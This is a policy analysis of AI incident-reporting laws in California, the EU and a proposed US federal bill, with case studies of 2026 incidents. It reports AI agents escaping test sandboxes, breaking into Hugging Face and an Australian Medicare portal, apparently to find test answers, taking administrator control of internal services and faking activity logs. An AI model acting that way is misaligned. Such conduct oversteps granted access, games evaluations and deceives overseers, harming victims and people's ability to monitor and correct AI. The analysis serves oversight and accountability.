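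The bill could produce too many reports. Its rule on attempts to circumvent safeguards sets no minimum level of seriousness, and a widely used coding agent may try to get around a permission setting many times a day. Reporting every attempt would make the important ones hard to find. The Commerce Department would have to "minimize unnecessary ambiguity, duplication, and undue reporting burden", and could presumably define a reportable attempt more narrowly.

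Reports would be exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. Litigants could not obtain them or use them as evidence against the developer that filed them. Governments could not use them to regulate or punish that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still act on a report to prevent harm, and a victim could still sue using other evidence. The department would have to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs of every report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if it described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. A developer that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million a day.

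The state laws already let each state designate a federal reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent" to its own or stricter, and a developer can then comply by following that rule. The seven-day deadline in Moran's bill would be stricter than California's fifteen days but looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois would also require the federal rule to mandate independent audits, which Moran's bill does not.

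Two other House bills would also require incident reports. One is the FRONTIER Act, and the other is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran sponsors with the Democrat Ted Lieu, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

### Open-weight models and smaller developers

The state reporting duties work best when the developer runs the model itself and can see what happens. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the original developer of an open-weight model cannot observe incidents on other people's machines.

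Suppose a logistics company downloads an open-weight frontier model and builds an agent on it, and the agent causes a fatal accident. The model's developer would have to report any critical safety incident it discovered involving the model, but it has no logs and may never hear of the accident. The logistics company has the logs, but the three state laws do not require it to report because it did not train a frontier model. A firm that had modified the model to remove its refusals would normally not have to report either. Moran's bill would cover that firm if its changes brought the model over a federal threshold, but would not cover a company that only ran the model.

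California and Illinois don't require developers to report incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous the agents built on them, though both states encourage it. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but, as with transparency reports, face no civil penalty if they don't.

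Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They would also extend reporting across the supply chain, from the original developer to the deployer. This would put the duty on the logistics company, the organisation most likely to know what happened. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system to tell both the provider and the authorities, though those rules do not apply yet.

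Requiring every deployer to report incidents could burden thousands of small businesses, some of which would not know whether a failed task counted as an incident. Matias and Zhang accept that there are no agreed standards for AI incidents yet, and call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. A duty limited to deaths, serious injuries and break-ins would avoid much of the burden. It would not reach a criminal who runs a downloaded model under a false name, so the authorities would still depend on victims to report those cases.

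## What was and was not reported in the incidents of 2026

A reporting duty should be easiest to enforce on developers that run their own agents, because they have the logs. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. GovAI notes that the public learnt of such incidents only from independent researchers, the companies, victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

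| Incident | Event (2026) | Discovery by the owner | Notice to the victim | Publication | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | None in California, according to the state; probably one under the EU code |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | No AI-specific duty in Australia |
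| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | None in California on the same reasoning; EU code if serious |
| Google's model and three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | By 24 September | Same as Anthropic |
| Meta's models and outside systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August | None in California on the same reasoning; EU AI Act if serious |

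### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from attacking real systems. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

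Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal network led its staff to the agents. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face told them that it had replaced two of these because of the attack. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had probably played a role, and it told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

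*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, in Tom's Hardware, counts the ten days from the start of the attack. The delay arose because OpenAI had not noticed the attack. It told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, so a shorter reporting deadline would not have helped.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. It took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

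A duty to report near misses might have covered these events. Under a seven-day deadline like the one in Moran's bill, a report on the events of late May would have been due in early June. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due by 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face, and a report on the 5 July discovery by 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Even an early report would have helped only if an official had read it promptly and recognised that the tests should stop.

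### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the access controls of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

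Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found the break-in during a review of billions of test and training runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the break-in nine days after the email was sent.

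Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The government also had to explain why its own systems had missed the intrusion.

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find this break-in and then at least four more to tell the victim. A reporting deadline could have shortened the second delay, but Australia had no AI law that imposed one. California's law would have been a poor substitute because it requires companies to report to California officials, who would have had no duty to tell the Australian government. If the break-in had counted as a critical safety incident that OpenAI discovered on 12 August, the report would have been due by 27 August.

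OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify affected organisations immediately (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Some of those notices may have concerned minor contacts rather than break-ins. In late September, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

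### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Press accounts of the other companies' cases contain fewer dates. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the tests back to April. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

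Google's case is harder to date than the others. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, says that a Gemini model gained access to three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's tests appear to have begun a month earlier.

In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no incidents. Google and Meta were among those that had said nothing, and the public later learnt that both had similar cases. Break-ins from as early as April became public only after OpenAI's announcement in July, which suggests that publicity did more than any reporting law to reveal them.

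Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, signed the EU's code of practice. Its five-day reporting deadline would have applied if a model they sold in Europe had carried out a serious cyberattack. Meta, which did not sign, had only the AI Act's general duty to report. The EU rules do not require the AI Office to publish these reports, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies sent any.

### Why California did not require a report

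Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Mission Local). He seems right about the three parts of the definition that require actual harm.

Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's technical report describes agents stealing credentials, code and data, but not frontier weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

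Under SB 53, a loss of control must also cause death or injury to be reportable. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, since they attacked another company for three days without anyone at OpenAI knowing. The attack was not reportable because the damage was to computers and confidential information.

Harm from a catastrophic risk is a closer fit, because SB 53 defines such a risk to include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Read narrowly, this rule requires the harm itself to be catastrophic, and no public account puts Hugging Face's losses near the $1 billion threshold. A broader reading would also cover a smaller harm that came from a risk of that size. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests the agents were close to causing damage on that scale, though an attack on a company that supplies much of the AI industry might arguably have spread.

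Deception is the difficult category because it can count as an incident without causing harm. Mission Local reports that a review by the research nonprofit METR found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking, although KQED states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

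The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could reasonably conclude that this condition is met when agents hide their activity and then break into another company. OpenAI could answer that the agents were cheating on a test without their usual safeguards and had no aim of causing mass harm. Snow's answer on 10 August does not settle the question, because METR's findings came out 16 days later and he may not have known about the logs. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not address the deception rule.

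Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. New York and Illinois have copied the definition, so from January 2027 it would be similarly unclear whether an identical breach had to be reported there. If it did not, their 72-hour deadlines would not apply.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI. This doesn't prove that it was obliged to, since a company may report as a precaution. The European rules fit the breach better because the code covers serious cyberattacks even if nobody is injured. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, while the other was an internal research model, which the AI Act covers less clearly. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, the code's five-day deadline fell on 25 July. The European Commission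 could not yet fine developers in July.

### Who investigated

OpenAI led the investigation of its own breach, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw it. CrowdStrike, a security company working with OpenAI's lawyers, helped to check the main findings. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI published its technical report.

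OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they could review as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the warning signs in May and OpenAI's response after the attack. METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or the quality of its investigation and repairs.

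The review is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not establish whether OpenAI's managers acted reasonably on what they knew, which is the central issue in a negligence claim. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, similarly complained to Mission Local that the review hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

With help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, Australia's government opened its own forensic investigation rather than leaving the inquiry to OpenAI. The investigators could examine the government's servers, but OpenAI held the agent's records. The government also set up a taskforce to review how it handles AI-related cyber incidents.

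### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations. The second column applies each one to the incidents.

| Recommendation | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | Officials could have heard about the escapes in May and June before the attack on Hugging Face |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the known break-ins happened at these stages |
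| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could not have kept its own decisions out of the review |
| Require more reliable identification of agents | Hugging Face might have known whose agents they were before 20 July |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Every developer would need records like those that let OpenAI find the Medicare break-in weeks later |
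| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI might have contacted Services Australia sooner |
| Require repair plans, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers could have checked their own test environments sooner |

The near-miss rule would make the most difference in California. SB 53's definition does not exclude unreleased models, so adding internal use to the law would do little as long as most incidents had to injure someone before they were reportable. In the EU, expressly covering internal use would matter more, because the AI Act mainly regulates models on the market.

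As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident. Their paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), counts an event as an incident if it caused harm or could have done so. A legislature adopting this definition would still have to decide how likely and how serious the harm must be.

In Carnegie's November report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues say California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also discuss how officials should sort incoming reports, which matters more if the duty to report widens. Better administration could help with doubtful cases such as deception, but only the Legislature can remove the requirement that somebody be hurt.

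OpenAI asked California on 22 August to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (Diario TI, 2026) describes two proposals. The first would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach other organisations' security and expose confidential information. The second would require them to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, particularly against models' attempts to get around internal controls.

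Those changes would address OpenAI's main failure in July, which was not noticing the attack. But as Diario TI describes them, they would not change which incidents a developer must report. A company that monitors its agents well could discover a break-in that injured nobody and still have no duty to tell the state.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, presents the request as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. Diario TI is more cautious, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones but did not name SB 53. OpenAI more clearly opposed SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits.

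OpenAI made its request nine days before the Legislature's deadline for passing bills. No amendment to SB 53's reporting rules appears to have passed by early December 2026. The two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September do not change the definition of a critical safety incident. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere.

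Moran's federal bill would already cover unauthorised access, even without injury. If the Commerce Department had included these models, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face would have been due by 27 July and its report on Medicare by 19 August, 22 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The Medicare report would have gone to the department, and the bill would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government directly.

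### The case against wider reporting

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, warned in May 2026 that badly designed reporting rules can be "too broad to be actionable or too narrow to enable meaningful oversight". Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates incident reporting from sharing information among companies and from responding to an emergency. The Forum argues that a rule meant to do all three may do none of them well. SB 53 was too narrow for the Hugging Face breach, but a broader rule could be too broad to act on.

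OpenAI reviewed billions of its agents' runs, and its technical report calls cheating on tests a common problem. If one run in a million included an attempt to get past a restriction, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Most would concern an agent that failed and gave up. An office with a few specialists might take weeks to reach the report that mattered, and the paperwork would leave companies less time for serious cases.

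A narrower duty to report only successful break-ins at other organisations would largely avoid this. California's attorney general counts 80 known incidents at OpenAI, and even if all were break-ins, a state office could read 80 reports. But this duty would miss the warning signs inside OpenAI's own network in May and June. Those would need a separate rule for serious near misses, perhaps limited to agents that reach the internet without permission or take control of the systems that contain them.

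Confidentiality is a better objection to publishing reports than to requiring them. An early account of the Medicare break-in could have shown criminals how to enter the portal before Services Australia fixed it. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A government database of unrepaired security flaws would still attract hackers. Officials could reduce that risk by asking first for the victim, the date and the type of incident, and leaving the technical details with the developer until the flaw is fixed.

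Early reports will also contain mistakes. On 19 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked its own network but not that they had attacked Hugging Face. A report filed that day would have been incomplete, but regulators can accept a short first notice and ask for corrections later, as under the EU code. Kwon's admission in Sydney also supports this approach.

### Enforcement since October

Authorities have mostly responded with general consumer, nuisance and investigative powers rather than the AI reporting laws. On 30 September a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, the inquiry concerns the dangers their technology may pose to consumers and is the first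 official federal enforcement action to look into rogue agents. The Commission does not appear to have brought a case as a result of the inquiry by early December.

Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states seeking information about the breach, and Iowa was among the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October.

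California has gone furthest in investigating the breach itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the inquiry also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models.

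On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests, and says this failure created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a clean river. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. He also stresses that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

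The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation and an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, so the order would matter much more to OpenAI. Unless the court dismisses the case early, the state can demand internal records and question employees about the alerts in May and June, which OpenAI excluded from METR and Redwood's review.

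## Whether the fear of liability discourages reporting

California can use its lawsuit to find out what OpenAI's staff did about the alerts in May and June only because OpenAI monitored its agents and kept records. A developer that did not monitor its agents would have had no alerts to explain. Incident reports create a similar problem, because a plaintiff may be able to use one as evidence that the developer knew of a danger.

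### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from testing their products, and from investigating further when a test finds a possible problem. Test results can help a plaintiff prove that the product causes a certain kind of harm. They can also show that the company knew about the harm, which exposes it to punitive damages. Bad publicity would discourage testing even if nobody could sue.

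Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test and report. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable system for AI. That understates what the new state and European laws do, although their reporting deadlines still depend on what a developer notices. He worries more about AI because a few companies have most of the expertise and some of the worst risks, such as a model that evades human control, are poorly understood. If those companies don't look for the risks, few others can. He therefore calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

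Strict liability would not solve this. Plaintiffs could win without proving what the company knew, but proof of knowledge would still increase punitive damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more dangerous to the developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to host a model or publish its weights. If a criminal uses the hosted model, the developer's logs may prove it, but if the criminal downloads the weights, the victim may never be able to show which model was involved. The developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, a jury could at least treat that choice as careless.

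The main reply is that negligence law also punishes a failure to investigate, because a company is responsible for dangers it should have discovered as well as those it knew about. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania drug case, the court referred to "actual or constructive knowledge", the latter meaning what a reasonably careful company would have known. Courts can also make it easier to prove that the failure to investigate caused the harm. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if conduct is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

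*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that documenting risks can reduce a responsible developer's liability. It cites research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of risk management can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. Such records help a company that acted on what it found, but are less helpful if they show that staff saw an alert and let a test continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

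The reply also assumes that victims learn that an AI agent caused their loss and can trace the agent. Otherwise, they cannot argue about what its owner should have known. Ramakrishnan seems right that liability alone is not enough, and he has changed his mind about this. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he wanted the law to require developers to investigate risks and independent parties to check that they do. However, regulation can fail in the same way. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while the industry formally complied with the rules.

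### What silence costs

Suppose a purely self-interested developer discovers that its agent has damaged other companies' systems, and the law requires a report. If it reports, it will pay $50 million in claims, made up of $30 million in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages for ignoring a warning. If it stays silent and somebody finds out, it will pay $101 million, consisting of the same compensation, $70 million in punitive damages because it hid the incident, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. If nobody finds out, it pays nothing.

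If *p* is the chance of discovery, silence costs $101 million × *p* on average. It is cheaper than reporting if:

*p* < 50 ÷ 101 ≈ 49.5%

The table shows how different rules would change that figure.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence if discovered | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for failing to report | $50 million | $100 million | 50% |
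| $1 million penalty | $50 million | $101 million | 49.5% |
| $10 million penalty | $50 million | $110 million | 45.5% |
| $2 million a day for 200 days | $50 million | $500 million | 10% |
| $1 million penalty, no punitive damages if the developer reports | $30 million | $101 million | 29.7% |
| $1 million penalty, no claims at all if the developer reports | $0 | $101 million | Never cheaper |

California's penalty lowers the threshold by only half a percentage point. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but that would not have changed the threshold much either. The daily penalty in the table, which is the maximum in Moran's federal bill, would have a large effect if a court imposed it in full.

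If the chance of discovery is 20%, silence costs a developer $20.2 million on average, so a self-interested developer would not report. If audits or preserved logs raised that chance to 60%, silence would cost $60.6 million on average and reporting would be cheaper, even though California's penalty is small.

The developer could also avoid looking for incidents, so that it would have nothing to report or hide. Suppose it would owe only the $30 million in compensation if someone else traced the damage to it. That is less than the $50 million cost of reporting, however likely discovery is. Increasing the penalty for silence would not help, and could even give the developer more reason not to look.

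To address this, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators. In the example, $70 million in extra damages would raise the cost of ignorance to $100 million if someone traced the damage, almost the same as the cost of hiding it. He also suggests making directors and officers personally liable for some catastrophes if their company had not employed outside investigators. He doubts that even these measures would fully overcome the incentive not to look.

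The example leaves out a good reason to monitor agents, which is to stop small incidents before they become expensive. It also leaves out conscience and the hope of being trusted later. OpenAI was late to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, but it did so without any AI-specific law requiring it. However, Ramakrishnan quotes a finding that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court. A developer might therefore stay silent even if a report could not lead to a successful claim against it.

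### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, filed a crash report on time but left out the most damaging fact. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the standing order as it stood in 2023 required a company to report within a day of receiving notice of a crash, describe what happened before, during and after it, and send an update on the tenth day.

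On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports and first described it to NHTSA in an updated report on 3 November.

NHTSA already had a video of the dragging, which Cruise had supplied on 3 October. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says that Cruise's employees had tried to show the video in a call that morning, but the part with the dragging did not play. California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, did not receive the full video until 19 October.

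Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. It also agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance. In California it paid the maximum penalty of $112,500, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The three payments totalled about $2.1 million.

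Fortune (2024) reports that after the crash, Cruise suspended its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, and California revoked its licence to carry passengers without drivers. The omission cannot explain all of this, because state regulators said the cars were a danger to the public. But the possibility of losing a licence is a stronger reason to be candid than a fine of this size. California does not license frontier AI developers, so they do not face that risk there.

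Cruise's case does not prove that fear of lawsuits causes companies to hide things. Neither federal account cites such fear as a cause, and a company trying to conceal the dragging completely would be unlikely to have sent NHTSA the video. The case does show that officials need evidence they can compare with a company's own description, and that they can reward candour afterwards. Prosecutors agreed to the deferral partly because Cruise had investigated itself, published the findings and made witnesses available.

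### Aviation's confidential reports

The United States encourages people in aviation to report mistakes before they lead to a crash. Since 1976 the space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report errors and near misses to NASA. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

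The FAA may not use these reports to NASA in enforcement actions, except for information about accidents or crimes, which fall outside the scheme. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have established another violation by the same person in the previous five years.

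The scheme would not have protected Cruise after its crash, because accidents are excluded. It also does not stop an injured person from suing with other evidence. Its best use in AI would be for near misses like the ones inside OpenAI's network before the attack on Hugging Face. Anonymity would be harder to provide, though, because there are so few AI developers. AI engineers have no government licence to lose, so a promise not to suspend licences would not encourage them to report.

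The FAA has a separate programme for airlines and other companies, which is a closer model for AI developers. A company can avoid a civil penalty for an unintentional violation if it stops the violation immediately, fixes the cause and discloses the violation promptly, before the FAA discovers it. In the hypothetical example, however, waiving government penalties for developers that report would make no difference, because the whole cost of reporting comes from private claims.

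Moran's bill would address those claims by barring the use of a report as evidence against the developer. American courts already apply a similar idea to repairs. If a company makes a product safer after an accident, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents the plaintiff from using the change to prove negligence, so that fear of litigation does not discourage repairs.

### Whether a safe harbour rewards carelessness

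The usual objection to safe harbours for reporting is that companies will take less care if reporting an accident reduces what they pay for it. In the example, suppose the chance of discovery is 40%. Without a safe harbour, the developer stays silent and expects to pay $40.4 million. With a safe harbour from punitive damages, it reports and pays $30 million. A $35 million precaution that was certain to prevent the incident would therefore be worth buying without the safe harbour, but not with it.

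If $30 million covers all the harm, this is not a serious problem, because spending $35 million to prevent $30 million of harm would be wasteful. Victims would also be certain of full compensation, instead of having a 40% chance of receiving anything. The objection is stronger when compensation leaves out part of the harm, as it often does with purely financial loss. It is strongest against a safe harbour from all claims, because a careless developer could injure people, report it and owe nothing.

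A legislature could reduce the problem by protecting only prompt and complete reports, excluding reckless or repeated conduct, and requiring the developer to fix the cause. Victims should keep their right to compensation. These conditions would deny protection to a company that kept running the same agents after several break-ins, but they would make protection less certain. A developer's lawyers might advise silence if they could not tell whether a court would call its conduct reckless. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours before adopting them widely seems sensible, because nobody has measured how AI developers would respond.

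### Employees as a second source

Employees can tell the authorities about an incident even if their company decides not to. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter on the "right to warn" about advanced AI. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the letter criticised AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks.

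SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to AGORA's copy of the law, frontier developers may not retaliate against these employees, or use contracts to silence them, for reporting certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's safety and transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The protection can cover risks from models too small to count as frontier models.

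Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. They do not have to share a report with an executive whom the employee accuses. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can also recover lawyers' fees.

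These whistleblower protections have significant gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although outside testers may be among the first to see a model misbehave. They also do not cover employees who tell a journalist or the victim. An engineer who saw agents reach the internet without permission might struggle to show a catastrophic risk, but could instead report that the company had broken a promise in its published safety framework. California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report suspected legal violations to the government.

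The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as current and former employees from retaliation. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to the public, and security failures that could let a foreign entity steal AI technology. An engineer could warn officials about poorly secured model weights before anyone stole them. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide within 180 days, go to federal court. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

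## Whether a government can make an owner hand over a system

Officials who learn that a system is dangerous may want to test it themselves, keep a copy of its weights or take it from its owner. Governments already have wide powers to demand information, and the EU can also demand access for tests. Taking a system from its owner is much harder, because an American president would normally need a new statute and the government would usually have to pay the owner.

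| What the owner gives up | United States, early December 2026 | European Union, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports under state law; subpoenas in particular investigations | The Commission can demand it |
| Access for tests | Voluntary, outside particular investigations | The Commission can demand it |
| A copy of the weights | Search warrant or court order in a particular case | Possibly, as part of a compulsory evaluation |
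| The system itself | Forfeiture after some crimes; otherwise Congress would normally have to authorise it | Mainly a matter for member states, which must pay fair compensation |

### Surrendering a system unasked

No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require an owner to surrender its system without being asked, even if the owner finds it dangerous. California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws that start in January require developers to publish documents, report incidents and follow their own safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but a developer can meet all these requirements while keeping the model.

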